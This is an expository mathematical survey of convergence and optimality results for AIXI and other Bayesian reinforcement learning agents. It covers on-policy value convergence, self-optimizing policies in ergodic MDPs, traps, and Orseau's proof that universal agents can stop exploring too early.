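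AIXI also needs probabilities for percepts several cycles ahead. The probability of the next r percepts is a product of r factors, and if each factor converges, so does the product. This argument works only when r has a fixed upper limit, which is why Hutter's theorem of 2000 assumes a bounded horizon. For example, suppose the true percept in every cycle k is certain, and ξ gives it probability 1 − 1/k. The squared errors have a finite sum, but an agent in cycle k that looks k cycles ahead multiplies k such factors and gives the true sequence of percepts a probability of only about ½.

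The restriction was awkward for Hutter, who wanted the agent to plan for its whole lifetime or without any limit. He noted that he had shown ξ to be a good approximation only for agents whose age is much greater than their horizon, which is never true of an agent that plans for its whole lifetime.

### The value of the policy being followed

Errors cannot accumulate as they did in the last example if the mixture dominates μ. If the true percepts are certain, ξ(e_1:n || a_1:n) can only fall as n grows, but dominance keeps it above a fixed positive number, so it approaches a positive limit. Suppose the limit is 0.20 and the current value is 0.21. Then the mixture gives a probability of 0.20/0.21, or about 95%, to the entire remaining future. As the current value gets closer to the limit, this probability approaches 1.

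Blackwell and Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962, which also covers random sources. It assumes that any event with probability zero under a predictor Q also has probability zero under the true distribution P. The two then "merge" as the data come in, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event goes to zero with P-probability one. These events may concern the whole infinite future, such as whether a certain percept will ever occur again.

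Leike uses this theorem to prove a result about value. Following a policy π in μ generates one distribution over histories, and following it in ξ generates another. The policy contributes the same factors to both, so dominance carries over to these distributions, and dominance implies the condition that Blackwell and Dubins require. Since the normalised reward lies between 0 and 1, the values of π in ξ and μ differ by no more than the largest difference between the two distributions. For every policy π and every environment μ in the class,

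V^π_ξ(h) − V^π_μ(h) → 0 with probability one

as the history h, generated by π and μ, grows. This is on-policy value convergence. It holds for any discounting, including weights that let the horizon grow with the agent's age. Hutter's book of 2005 contained a weaker version, in which the difference goes to zero in expectation.

Leike also proves the same convergence without Bayesian averaging, for a learner that relies at each moment on the single environment whose description, combined with that of the percepts so far, is shortest.

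None of these limit results gives a useful rate of convergence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls convergence with an unbounded horizon somewhat surprising and good news for AIXI, but warns that it can be slow. The paper's open problems include proving that convergence is reasonably fast when the horizon grows slowly.

### Actions the agent does not take

On-policy convergence holds for every policy, including bad ones. An agent that always presses the worse of two buttons will learn how little reward that button gives. Leike points out that another policy may have a higher value in μ than the agent's own, while the agent believes its value is lower. The agent then has no reason to follow that other policy and may never discover its mistake.

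In the earlier button example, the agent stuck to the right button because it looked only one cycle ahead and ignored what it might learn. Looking further ahead helps, but not always enough. Suppose an agent can choose "up" or "down" in every cycle. Up always gives a reward of ½. The agent assigns prior weight 0.9 to down always giving a reward of 0, and 0.1 to down always giving a reward of 1. In fact, down always gives 1.

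As long as the agent plays up, both candidates correctly predict a reward of ½ with certainty. The prediction error is therefore zero from the first cycle, and the agent's estimate of its policy's value, ½, is correct. Since both candidates assign probability 1 to each percept, the posterior weights never change from 0.9 and 0.1. The theorem on value convergence holds even though the agent receives half the reward it could.

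Would a Bayes-optimal agent try down? With geometric discounting, the current cycle carries a share 1 − γ of the value and the future carries the share γ. If the trial succeeds, which has probability 0.1 by the agent's own reckoning, it receives 1 now and keeps playing down, for a value of 1. If the trial fails, it receives 0 now and returns to up, for a value of γ/2. The trial is therefore worth

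0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × γ/2 = 0.1 + 0.45γ

and always playing up is worth 0.5. The trial is better only if γ exceeds 8/9. With γ = 0.95 it is worth 0.5275 and the agent tries down once, which is enough to learn the truth. With γ = 0.85 it is worth 0.4825 and the agent plays up. Postponing the trial does not help, because the agent will face the same comparison with the same beliefs in the next cycle. If it doesn't try down in cycle 1, it never will.

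Given its prior and its discounting, the agent is right to decline, because the likely small loss outweighs the unlikely large gain. An agent with the weights 1/(t(t+1)), whose horizon grows with age, would behave differently. Cycle 1 carries half of all the remaining weight, so a trial then puts a lot of reward at risk. Each later cycle carries a smaller share of the weight remaining at that point, and from cycle 9 onwards a trial is better than never trying. The best time to try is cycle 16 or 17, which are equally good.

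### Two tasks that limit every agent

Hutter also knew in 2000 that AIXI could not match AIμ's total reward in every environment. One might hope for a single policy whose expected total reward over T cycles falls short of the best policy's by an amount that grows more slowly than T in every environment, so that the average loss per cycle approaches zero as T grows. A universal predictor achieves this in passive prediction.

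In his counterexample, the first action sends the agent to heaven or hell, and later actions make no difference. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and two possible environments, μ_0 and μ_1. In μ_0, an agent whose first action is 0 receives a reward of 1 in every cycle, and an agent whose first action is 1 receives 0 in every cycle. In μ_1 the rewards are swapped. An agent that knows the environment earns T in T cycles, but an agent with a fixed first action earns nothing in one of the two environments. An agent that chooses its first action by a fair coin toss earns T/2 on average in either environment, which is T/2 less than the informed agent.

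The agent can't recover this loss by learning more. After one cycle it knows where it is, and if it is in hell, it correctly predicts a reward of 0 for the rest of its life. Hutter later concluded from the example that no universal agent, AIXI included, can be self-optimizing in general. He also noted that both environments are non-ergodic MDPs. Later work on traps starts from this same problem.

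In another of Hutter's examples, no mistake is irreversible, but learning takes an extremely long time. One action in a large set Y always gives a reward of 1, and all the others give 0. The correct action, like most actions in Y, has no description much shorter than itself, so its complexity is about log₂|Y| bits. An agent that doesn't know the correct action can only try them one by one, and whatever order it uses, the correct one may come last. It can therefore make close to |Y| errors, which is about 2^K(μ).

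A lock with a 20-bit code has 2^20, or about a million, combinations, and a failed attempt rules out only one. Suppose instead that a source prints the code over and over, one bit at a time, and a predictor guesses each bit. The source, like the lock, has a complexity of about 20 bits, but by Solomonoff's bound the predictor makes at most about 28 wrong guesses, plus a constant. The predictor sees the correct bit after every guess, while the agent at the lock learns only that its attempt was wrong.

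Hutter proved a matching upper bound for the special case in which AIXI guesses the next bit of a computable binary sequence z, receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and plans one cycle ahead. One environment program computes z and rewards the correct guesses. Its length is K(z) plus a constant, so its weight α is 2^−K(z) up to a constant factor. AIXI chooses the guess for which the programs predicting a reward have the greatest total weight. This total is at least α, because the program that computes z predicts a reward for the correct guess. If AIXI guesses wrong, no reward arrives, and all the programs that predicted one drop out of the sum. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so AIXI can guess wrong at most 1/α times.

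This bound grows exponentially with K(z), whereas the bound for a passive predictor grows only in proportion to K(z). The predictor's forecasts for 0 and 1 share the same total probability, so when it picks the likelier bit and is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight is eliminated. AIXI's forecasts of reward after guessing 0 and after guessing 1 don't share a total in this way, because its mixture includes programs that reward both guesses and programs that reward neither. One error may therefore eliminate only a small fraction of the weight.

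For the agents Hutter had in mind, a bound of 2^K(μ) errors is useless. They have far more possible actions than cycles to try them in, so the bound would allow an error in every cycle. He concluded that for active agents, a useful bound must depend on something besides the complexity of the environment, or apply only to a restricted class of environments.

He also saw one way to use such a bound. After some time, the bound on the remaining errors depends on how complex the environment still is, given the percepts so far. If the code for the lock is written on the wall and the agent has seen it, the rest of the environment may take only a few bits to describe, and then the exponential bound is small too. Hutter uses a similar argument to show that AIXI can learn from a teacher.

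### The claim and the missing condition

Hutter called an agent universally optimal if it can learn any learnable task and no other program can learn significantly faster, measured in cycles of interaction. He expected AIXI to be universally optimal, but admitted that he had trouble stating this claim precisely enough to prove it.

He then proposed a weaker criterion, which does not hold an early mistake against the agent forever. Consider the history that AIXI in fact produces. In each cycle, ask what AIμ would do if it found itself in that same history, and count a wrong decision if AIXI does something else. Let D_n be the expected number of wrong decisions in the first n cycles. AIXI has asymptotically learned the environment if

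D_n / n → 0 as n → ∞

In hell, AIXI has made one wrong decision, in cycle 1. Nothing it does after that matters, so AIμ could do no better from the same position. Hutter considered this criterion fairer, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. The task with one correct action is also compatible with the criterion, because an agent that tries the actions in Y one by one makes at most |Y| − 1 wrong decisions, and the fraction of its decisions that are wrong tends to zero. But the up/down agent with γ = 0.85 fails the criterion. AIμ would play down in every cycle and this agent never does, so D_n/n is always 1.

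Hutter claimed that AIXI, with its horizon going to infinity, can asymptotically learn "every problem μ of relevance". He included "of relevance" because he could not rule out that AIXI would fail in some strange environments, which he expected to be irrelevant to artificial intelligence. He didn't define relevance, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a counterexample. The up/down example does not contradict the claim as he stated it, because an undiscounted agent that expects to live for more than 9 cycles would try down. Hutter thought a proof might be feasible because learning theory has many theorems of this type. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), later work showed that AIXI does not converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment.

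Hutter discussed how a proof might go. If AIXI's value estimates converged to the true values for all actions, its choices should converge to those of AIμ. However, a tiny error in the estimates could still reverse the order of two almost equally good actions. Hutter suggested weighting each wrong decision by the value it loses, so that such cases hardly count.

The more serious problem is that AIXI has to compare the action it takes with actions it does not take, and his theorem covers only the former. He therefore introduced an extra condition and called an environment uniform if, for some constant c, the error of ξ on any possible action and percept is at most c times its error on the action and percept that actually occur:

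|μ(e′ | h a′) − ξ(e′ | h a′)| ≤ c · |μ(e | h a) − ξ(e | h a)|, for all a′ and e′

When the error on the right goes to zero, so do all the errors on the left. Hutter stated that one can prove D_n/n → 0 for uniform environments and a bounded horizon, with wrong decisions weighted by how bad they are.

The condition can hold when the agent guesses coin tosses. If the agent is certain that exactly one of the two possible guesses earns a reward each time, the probabilities of a reward after guessing heads and after guessing tails always sum to 1. Any error in one probability then means an equally large error in the other, so the agent learns about both guesses from every toss.

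The up/down environment violates the condition. After up, the error is 0. After down, a reward of 1 has true probability 1, but the mixture gives it probability 0.1, so the error is 0.9, and no constant times 0 is as large as 0.9. Hutter acknowledged that some relevant environments are not uniform either, and left the details for later. His proof sketch therefore did not cover all the environments he had made the claim about.

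## The self-optimizing theorem and ergodic decision processes (2002–2008)

In 2000, Hutter had found environments, including the "heaven and hell" example, in which no agent can be sure of doing well. Two years later, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, he moved from studying AIXI in every computable environment to studying Bayesian agents that mix over an arbitrary class of environments. He proved that such an agent succeeds in its class whenever some agent can. The proof takes only a few lines, and the harder task is finding classes in which some agent can succeed.

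### The theorem for a fixed lifetime

Let M be a finite or countably infinite class of environments, each with a positive prior weight w(ν), and let ξ be their mixture. The agent runs for m cycles. For now, V^π_ν is the expected total reward of the policy π in ν, and V*_ν is the highest expected total reward of any policy in ν. V^Bayes_ν is the expected total reward in ν of the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises expected total reward in ξ.

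Hutter calls policies self-optimizing for M if their average reward per cycle approaches that of an agent that knows the environment, whichever environment in M is the true one:

V^π_ν / m − V*_ν / m → 0 as m → ∞, for every ν in M

The policy π may differ for each lifetime m. The theorem states that if any self-optimizing policies exist for M, then the Bayes-optimal policies for the mixture over M are self-optimizing too. The existence of self-optimizing policies is clearly also a necessary condition. The theorem requires nothing else of M, and the weights can be any positive numbers that sum to 1.

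The proof uses the linearity of value, V^π_ξ = Σ_ν w(ν) V^π_ν. Take any policy π, and let Δ be the amount by which it falls short of the optimum, averaged over the prior. Then

w(μ) (V*_μ − V^Bayes_μ) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) (V*_ν − V^Bayes_ν) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν) (V*_ν − V^π_ν) = Δ

No policy beats the informed agent, so none of the terms in the first sum is negative, and a single term can't exceed the whole sum. The second inequality holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest value in the mixture, so its average shortfall is the smallest possible. Dividing by w(μ) gives

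V*_μ − V^Bayes_μ ≤ Δ / w(μ)

The policy π can be an impractical one invented only for the proof. For the button machine, suppose some policy falls short by at most 50 rewards in 10,000 cycles under either candidate, so Δ is at most 50. The Bayesian agent gives each candidate weight ½, so it falls short by at most 100 rewards, or 0.01 per cycle, whichever candidate is true.

With a simplicity prior, the factor 1/w(μ) is about 2^K(μ), which is about a million for an environment of 20 bits. It does not depend on m, so it makes no difference in the limit, but it can greatly affect how many cycles the agent needs.

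If M is infinite, the proof needs one more step, because the policies π may approach the optimum at a different speed in each environment, and there may be no slowest speed. For any ε > 0, some finite set of environments has weights that add up to at least 1 − ε. The other environments contribute at most ε to the average shortfall per cycle, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Within the finite set, the shortfall per cycle eventually drops below ε, so Δ/m eventually drops below 2ε. This argument gives no rate of convergence, because a smaller ε may bring slower environments into the finite set.

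Linearity also implies the other result in the paper's title, that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal for M. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of M and strictly better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average value, and by linearity this average is its value in the mixture, which the Bayes-optimal policy already maximizes.

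Hutter also shows that the gain from switching to another policy, weighted by the prior, cannot exceed the weighted loss elsewhere. For example, the up/down agent with γ = 0.85 gives weight 0.9 to the candidate in which down is worthless. If it tried down once, it would lose 0.075 in that candidate and gain 0.5 in the other, so the weighted loss of 0.0675 exceeds the weighted gain of 0.05. The agent is therefore Pareto-optimal, although it receives only half the reward it could in the true environment. Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for a good agent, but Leike later proved that every policy meets it in the class of all computable environments.

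Hutter points out that the theorem so far shows only that an agent built to run for a million cycles will have a better average than one built to run for a thousand, not that any single agent improves as it runs.

### The discounted theorem

To make a statement about one agent that grows older, Hutter returns to discounting. From here on, V^π_ν(h) is again the normalised discounted value of π after the history h. This value is linear too, with posterior weights w(ν | h) in place of the prior ones, so the same proof gives

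V*_μ(h) − V^Bayes_μ(h) ≤ Δ(h) / w(μ | h)

Here Δ(h) is the average shortfall, under the posterior, of a comparison policy π_k that may change with the cycle k. The denominator, which is the posterior weight of the true environment, now also changes from cycle to cycle. If it could fall towards zero, the bound might be useless even if Δ(h) went to zero.

To rule this out, let z be the probability of the percepts so far under ξ, divided by their probability under μ. The posterior weight of μ is w(μ)/z, so it is enough to show that z does not grow without limit. In the button machine, suppose μ is ν_1 and the agent presses left in cycle 1, when z = 1. A reward has probability 0.8 under ν_1 and 0.6 under ξ, so z falls to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 if a reward arrives and rises to 0.4/0.2 = 2 if it doesn't. The expected value of z after the press is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, the same as before.

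In general, the expected next value of z is its present value times the total probability that ξ gives to the percepts that are possible under μ. That total is at most 1, so z never rises in expectation, whatever the agent does. A process with this property is called a supermartingale. The probabilist Joseph Doob proved that a nonnegative supermartingale converges to a finite value with probability one. The posterior weight of μ therefore converges to a positive number. By a related inequality, z has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 100. In the button machine, the true candidate's weight therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling below 0.005.

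The theorem follows. If there are comparison policies π_1, π_2, … whose values approach the optimal value in every environment of M, then the value of the Bayes-optimal policy approaches the optimal value in the true environment. The comparison policies need not form a sensible plan together. For example, π_k might act at random for a while, starting in cycle k, and then use what it has learned. An agent that took its action in each cycle k from π_k would act at random forever, because π_k is only starting its random phase in cycle k. But the proof uses π_k only to show what value is achievable from cycle k onwards, and the Bayes-optimal policy is one consistent plan.

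### Which histories the theorem covers

Values now depend on the history, so the theorem must specify how the history is generated. In Hutter's statement, "with probability one" refers to the percepts, and the past actions are arbitrary. If the premise holds for a given sequence of past actions, the conclusion holds for that sequence too.

In the up/down environment, suppose the agent has always played up and so does not know whether down gives 1 or 0. With γ = 0.85, a comparison policy that now tries down loses 0.075 in the candidate where down gives 0, while a policy that never tries it loses 0.5 in the candidate where down gives 1. These losses are the same however long the agent has played, so on this history no sequence of comparison policies approaches the optimum in both candidates. The theorem's premise therefore fails, and an agent that plays up forever does not contradict the theorem.

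If something forces the agent to play down once, it knows which candidate is true. The premise then holds from cycle 2 onwards, and so does the conclusion.

Leike writes that the theorem has been "a source of great confusion" because Hutter's 2005 book does not say clearly how the histories arise. A reader could take the premise to mean that each comparison policy must do well on histories it generates itself. The policy "try down in cycle 1, then play whichever action is better" does this in both candidates. If that were enough, the theorem would imply that the up/down agent learns to play down, which is false for γ = 0.85.

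Leike restates the theorem with an explicit policy π that, together with μ, generates the history. If the comparison policies approach the optimal value in every candidate on such histories, then the Bayes-optimal policy also approaches the optimal value in μ on them. He interprets π as a policy that explores for the Bayesian agent. Given enough exploration, the agent learns what it needs, but it may not explore enough when it chooses its own actions. Showing that it learns from its own actions requires taking the Bayes-optimal policy itself as π. If the premise then holds for every μ in M, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap to the optimal value goes to zero with probability one on the agent's own history.

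The two versions also differ in where the percepts come from, which is each candidate ν in Hutter's premise and the true environment μ in Leike's. Either premise works, provided that the same policy supplies the actions. If the gap in some candidate ν does not close on a history from μ, the posterior weight of ν goes to zero on that history with probability one, so ν stops contributing to Δ(h).

The histories that a Bayes-optimal policy produces are hard to characterise, so Hutter recommends proving the premise for all possible action histories. His main example is a class in which this is feasible.

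### What "ergodic" means

Hutter considers MDPs with finitely many states and calls an MDP ergodic if some policy makes the agent visit every state infinitely often with probability one. The agent can then always return to any state it has left. A poor policy may still keep it in a few states forever, but it could reach the others by switching to a different policy.

Other authors define "ergodic" differently. Leike calls an MDP ergodic if every policy leads from any state to any other in a finite expected number of steps. If only some policy has to do so, he calls the MDP weakly communicating, which is close to what Hutter calls ergodic. In *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg requires some agent to turn the MDP into a Markov chain that is irreducible (every state can lead to every other) and aperiodic (returns to a state are not confined to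 multiples of some number of steps greater than 1).

The definitions disagree even about very small examples:

| MDP | Hutter | Leike | Legg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms; the agent chooses to stay or to switch | ergodic | not ergodic | ergodic |
| A lamp that alternates between on and off, whatever the agent does | ergodic | ergodic | not ergodic |
| Heaven and hell | not ergodic | not ergodic | not ergodic |

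In the two rooms, the policy "always stay" never reaches the other room, which violates the stronger condition. A guarantee for MDPs that are ergodic under every policy therefore need not apply to the two rooms, even though every move there can be reversed. The lamp returns to each state only after an even number of steps.

### Exploring for m^(2/3) cycles

To apply his theorem to ergodic MDPs, as he defines them, Hutter needs only one sequence of policies that succeeds, and it can be crude. His policy acts at random for the first k_0 of m cycles. It then estimates every transition probability from the observed frequencies and follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact.

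Random actions do reach every state eventually. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and p the smallest nonzero transition probability. From any state there is a path of at most S − 1 steps to any other state. At each step, the agent picks the right action with probability 1/A, and the right transition then follows with probability at least p. The path therefore succeeds with probability at least (p/A)^(S−1). After one more action and transition, the expected number of times that the agent sees any given possible transition is at least

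(k_0 / S) · (p/A)^S

This number grows in proportion to k_0, so the error of the estimates shrinks like 1/√k_0. Hutter says that the average reward of the resulting policy then falls short by an amount of the same order. The agent can lose at most k_0 rewards during the random phase, or k_0/m per cycle. The two losses are of the same order, m^(−1/3), when k_0 is about m^(2/3).

If we ignore constants, an agent with a million cycles should explore for 10,000 of them, which makes both losses about 0.01 per cycle. If it explored for only 100 cycles, its estimates would be off by about 0.1. If it explored for 250,000, they would be off by only 0.002, but the agent would act at random for a quarter of its cycles.

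The constants can be enormous. With 5 states, 2 actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, the formula guarantees only one expected occurrence of the rarest transition per 16 million random cycles. Hutter did not try to optimise the policy. Leike cites a 2009 algorithm by Auer and colleagues whose total loss grows only with the square root of the number of cycles, up to logarithmic factors. By the inequality V*_μ − V^Bayes_μ ≤ Δ/w(μ), such improvements carry over to the Bayesian agent if its class is finite. For an infinite class, the theorem guarantees convergence but gives no rate.

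Accurate probability estimates do not automatically lead to nearly optimal reward, because a tiny error in one probability can change the value completely. For example, suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 in every cycle until it breaks down for good. Its long-run average reward is 1 if it never breaks down, but 0 if it breaks down with probability 0.001 per cycle. Estimating probabilities by counting transitions avoids this particular problem, since an impossible transition never occurs and its estimated probability is exactly zero. But a full proof needs a general continuity result for values in ergodic MDPs. According to Legg, Hutter's 2005 book assumed this result and left the proof to the reader as a large exercise. Legg proves it in an appendix to his thesis, following the plan suggested in the exercise. An earlier technical report, *Ergodic MDPs Admit Self-Optimising Policies* (Legg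 and Hutter, 2004), is also devoted to the subject.

Combined with the self-optimizing theorem, this shows that a Bayesian agent with a mixture over a finite or countable class of ergodic MDPs is self-optimizing. There are uncountably many ergodic MDPs, but those with rational transition probabilities form a countable class that comes arbitrarily close to all of them. Hutter adds that most of his results also hold for continuous families under mild conditions.

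The Bayesian agent does not need a random phase. It also behaves differently from an agent that knows its MDP, because a mixture of MDPs is usually not an MDP. In the button machine, for example, the mixture's probability of a reward from the left button depends on every earlier press of that button.

### Why the discount has to flatten out

In the discounted case, the comparison policy π_k ignores everything before cycle k. It explores at random for n cycles, estimates the transition probabilities and then exploits the estimates. Because it uses no past data and can always reach every state in an ergodic MDP, its performance does not depend on the earlier actions. The premise therefore holds for all action histories, including those the Bayes-optimal policy generates.

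The exploration phase must not use up much of the remaining value, though. Hutter requires that

γ_(k+1) / γ_k → 1

Neighbouring cycles then have almost equal weight when k is large, and any fixed number of cycles makes up a vanishing share of the remaining weight. The exploration phase can even grow with k, if it grows slowly enough. The estimates then become exact in the limit, while exploration's share of the remaining weight goes to zero.

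The weights 1/k² satisfy this condition. The total weight from cycle k onwards is about 1/k, so an agent that explores for 1,000 cycles starting at cycle 1,000,000 risks about 0.1% of its remaining value. Under geometric discounting, the ratio γ_(k+1)/γ_k is always γ. With γ = 0.999, the next 1,000 cycles carry 63% of the remaining weight, so exploring for that long risks 63% of the remaining value however old the agent is.

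In the up/down environment, the loss from an unsuccessful trial goes to zero under the weights 1/(t(t+1)), so the premise holds on every history. Under geometric discounting, the loss is the same at every time step, and no fixed γ is large enough for every prior. Leike notes that, for any bounded horizon, an unfortunate prior can stop a Bayesian agent from learning even in ergodic MDPs.

Hutter's condition allows the horizon to grow more slowly than the agent's age. Leike lists the weights e^(−√t)/√t, which satisfy the condition and lie between the two kinds. The remaining weight from cycle t onwards is about 2e^(−√t). Half of it lies within about the next 139 cycles when the agent is in cycle 10,000, and within about the next 1,387 when it is in cycle 1,000,000.

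Hutter believed his agent was the first purely Bayesian one to be self-optimizing for ergodic MDPs without a lifetime chosen in advance. As far as he knew, the result was new even for bandits, which are MDPs with a single state, such as a row of slot machines with unknown odds.

### Problems that reduce to ergodic MDPs

Legg classifies environments by how much of the history the next percept depends on, and shows that several standard problems are ergodic MDPs or can be rewritten as ergodic MDPs.

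If the next percept depends only on the last n cycles, we can treat those n cycles as one state. Bandits are ergodic because the agent can pull any lever at any time. In a classification problem, the agent sees a patient's measurements, sometimes with the diagnosis and sometimes with a question mark in its place, and earns a reward for a correct guess. The next patient doesn't depend on the guess, so mistakes have no lasting effect.

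Repeated games, such as an endless series of chess matches of fixed maximum length, violate Legg's requirement of aperiodicity because a position that occurs only at the start of a match returns at fixed intervals. Legg therefore combines all the agent's moves in one match into a single large action, which makes the series of matches a bandit.

As he states it, this reduction uses a fixed list of moves for each match, which can't respond to what happens during the match. If each match consists of naming the side of a coin after seeing it, the best fixed list earns only ½ per match instead of 1. We can repair the reduction by letting each large action be a complete strategy, which specifies a move for everything the agent might see during the match. The number of strategies is still finite, though it may be huge even for short games.

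Some classes admit self-optimizing agents without being ergodic MDPs. Legg gives the example of searching for the maximum of a function with finitely many possible inputs, where the agent's reward in each cycle is the best value found so far. An agent that tries all the inputs one by one eventually finds the maximum. The example also shows that being self-optimizing implies little about speed, because this exhaustive search is as self-optimizing as any clever search.

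### Environments that let the agent catch up

Ergodic MDPs allow the agent to return to any earlier state. But an agent that only seeks reward does not need to return if it can recover its earlier rate of reward. In *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2006) use this idea to define a condition without referring to states.

They imagine two people in the same environment. B has acted optimally from the start. A has taken k arbitrary actions and then learns what the environment is. The environment is value-stable if A can catch up with B except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. More exactly, for every ε > 0 and every history of A's, there must be a policy for A such that

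B's reward − A's reward over the next n cycles ≤ d(k, ε) + εn

with probability at least 1 − φ(n, ε). Here d(k, ε)/k must go to zero as k grows, and the φ(n, ε) must have a finite sum over n. The bound φ must be the same for all histories. The optimal long-run average reward must also exist.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy, meaning that its long-run average reward equals the optimal one with probability one. The policy they construct acts on one hypothesis about the environment and occasionally tests another that predicts a higher average reward. If the predicted reward does not materialize, the policy drops the hypothesis it was testing. The tests continue forever but account for a shrinking share of the reward.

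Every finite-state ergodic MDP is value-stable with d = 0, because the expected time A needs to rejoin B's route does not depend on how long A has been making mistakes. One of their examples, which goes beyond finite-state MDPs, places an agent in front of an infinite row of slot machines. The agent can play the current machine, move one machine up the row, or return to the first. Moving earns nothing. If, for example, the machines pay with probability ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, the best long-run average is 1, although no single machine pays that much.

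An agent that knows the odds can reach this average by moving up the row more and more slowly, staying long enough with each machine that the reward lost by moving becomes negligible. It can be no further than machine number √t in cycle t. An agent that has wasted 10,000 cycles then needs about 100 moves to catch up, and one that has wasted k cycles needs about √k. Since √k/k goes to zero, the environment is value-stable.

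Ryabko and Hutter construct a class of environments in which catching up takes time proportional to k. The agent can recover from any mistake, yet no policy is self-optimizing for the class. There are two actions, a and b. In the environment ν_0, a always earns 1 and b always earns 0. For each number s, there is also an environment ν_s in which a earns 1 and b can earn 2, but only after the agent has played a at least s times and has then played b more times in a row than it has ever played a. Before that, b earns 0.

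An agent that has played a in 1,000 cycles must give up about 1,000 rewards to find out whether b will yield reward. If the true environment is ν_0, each such test pulls the agent's average down to ½ or less, so the average keeps falling back to that level if the agent tests forever. But if it ever stops testing, it misses the higher reward in some ν_s, because s might be larger than the number of times it has played a.

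The guarantee can also fail when the class of environments is uncountable. Every environment in which the agent must predict a fixed sequence of symbols is value-stable, because a wrong guess loses one reward and doesn't affect later ones. But for any deterministic predictor, there is a sequence on which all its guesses are wrong, so no policy can learn the class of all such environments. The class of computable sequences is countable and can be learned.

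### AIXI's own class

The self-optimizing theorem provides a different Bayesian agent for each class of environments. The agent for ergodic MDPs assigns no weight to other environments, so the theorem guarantees nothing if its true environment contains a trap. Legg uses separate symbols for AIXI's mixture and for mixtures over smaller classes, so the distinction is clear in his formulas. It is less clear in his preface, where he writes that universal agents converge to optimal behaviour "in any setting where this is at all possible for a general agent". This sounds like a claim about a single agent that learns each environment as well as any agent could.

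AIXI's class contains all computable environments, and for a fixed lifetime the heaven-and-hell pair is enough to violate the premise. If a policy chooses heaven in μ_0 with probability q, it chooses heaven in μ_1 with probability 1 − q, so its losses per cycle in the two environments add up to 1. Its average shortfall Δ/m is therefore at least the smaller of the two prior weights, however long the lifetime. If that weight is 2^−20 and the true environment is an ergodic MDP with weight 2^−50, the theorem's inequality gives an upper bound of at least 2^30 on the loss per cycle, which is uninformative because rewards never exceed 1.

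The discounted criterion does not count mistakes that the agent has already made, so after cycle 1 the heaven-and-hell pair no longer violates the premise. (Legg's own definition is stricter, as it compares the agent with an informed agent that has followed its own, better history.)

A trap that stays open does violate it. Take two environments in which up always earns ½. In the first, down always earns 1. In the second, down earns 0, and so does every action after it. Suppose an agent has always played up, and a share s of the remaining discount weight falls before its plan first plays down. The plan loses at least s/2 in the first environment and exactly (1 − s)/2 in the second. These losses add up to at least ½, so the plan loses at least ¼ in one of the two environments, at every age and with any discounting.

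The first of these environments is an ergodic MDP with a single state. Without the second, an agent whose horizon keeps growing would eventually try down and learn the truth. But a Bayesian agent that assigns more than half its weight to the trap chooses up forever, however far ahead it looks, because up provides no evidence about down. AIXI gives positive weight to both environments, and the self-optimizing theorem does not rule out that it also chooses up forever when the first is the true environment.

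## Proofs that AIXI stops exploring and that no agent can do everything (2010–2013)

Whether the up/down agent ever tries down depends on its prior and its discounting, but no prior lets a Bayesian agent learn every computable environment. Orseau (2010) proved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* for AIXI, for agents with an infinite horizon, and for every static prior, meaning initial weights that the agent changes only by Bayes' rule. For each such agent, there is a computable environment in which it stops exploring too early and never reaches the optimal value.

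### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

Suppose up always gives reward ½, while down gives 0 until some cycle k and 1 from then on. The agent assigns weight ½ to the candidate in which down always gives 0, and weight 2^−(k+1) to the candidate for each k = 1, 2, 3, …. It can find out whether the change has already happened by playing down once. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.95, a failed test lowers the value by 0.025, and a successful one raises it from ½ to 1.

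At the start, the agent assigns probability ½ to down yielding a reward at some point, so down is worth testing. If a test fails in cycle 5, it rules out k = 1 to 5. The later values of k have a total weight of only 1/64, against ½ for the candidate in which down never yields a reward, so the probability that down will ever yield one falls to 1/33. Another test, at any time, would gain at most ½ × 1/33, or about 0.015, and would lose about 0.024 on average. The agent therefore never tests again. Because of discounting, the agent also should not delay its early tests for long. If down starts to yield a reward in cycle 1,000, the agent has finished testing by then and receives ½ forever instead of 1.

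Late changes have to be unlikely in this example because the weights of infinitely many candidates must add up to at most 1. AIXI's weights have the same limit, but they shrink more irregularly because some huge numbers, such as 2 to the power 2^16, have very short descriptions. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) contains a small model with the same pattern. Its Bayesian agent must explore early, but once it has explored in cycle 100 or later, further exploration is too unlikely to increase its reward.

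This is not yet a proof for AIXI. If the horizon grows with age, a single failed test loses a smaller and smaller share of the remaining value, so the agent might keep testing even as its chances of success shrink. Orseau's proof avoids this problem by using an environment where the loss from exploring grows as the agent gets older. He published the general theorem in 2013, in *Asymptotic Non-learnability of Universal Agents with Computable Horizon Functions*, and Leike gives a short proof of it.

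In the environment μ, the agent can stay or explore. Staying gives a reward of ½ in every cycle. If the agent explores in cycle t, it receives no reward for n cycles and then has the same choice again. Here n is the effective horizon H_t(1/t), so the rewards after those n cycles carry at most 1/t of the remaining discount weight. With γ = 0.95, n is 135 in cycle 1,000 and 270 in cycle 1,000,000. With the discount weights 1/(t(t+1)), n is already 999,000 in cycle 1,000.

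Suppose a Bayes-optimal agent explored infinitely often in μ. Whenever it starts to explore, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t. By on-policy value convergence, its estimate of that value approaches the true value. So its estimates at the times when it starts to explore must approach zero.

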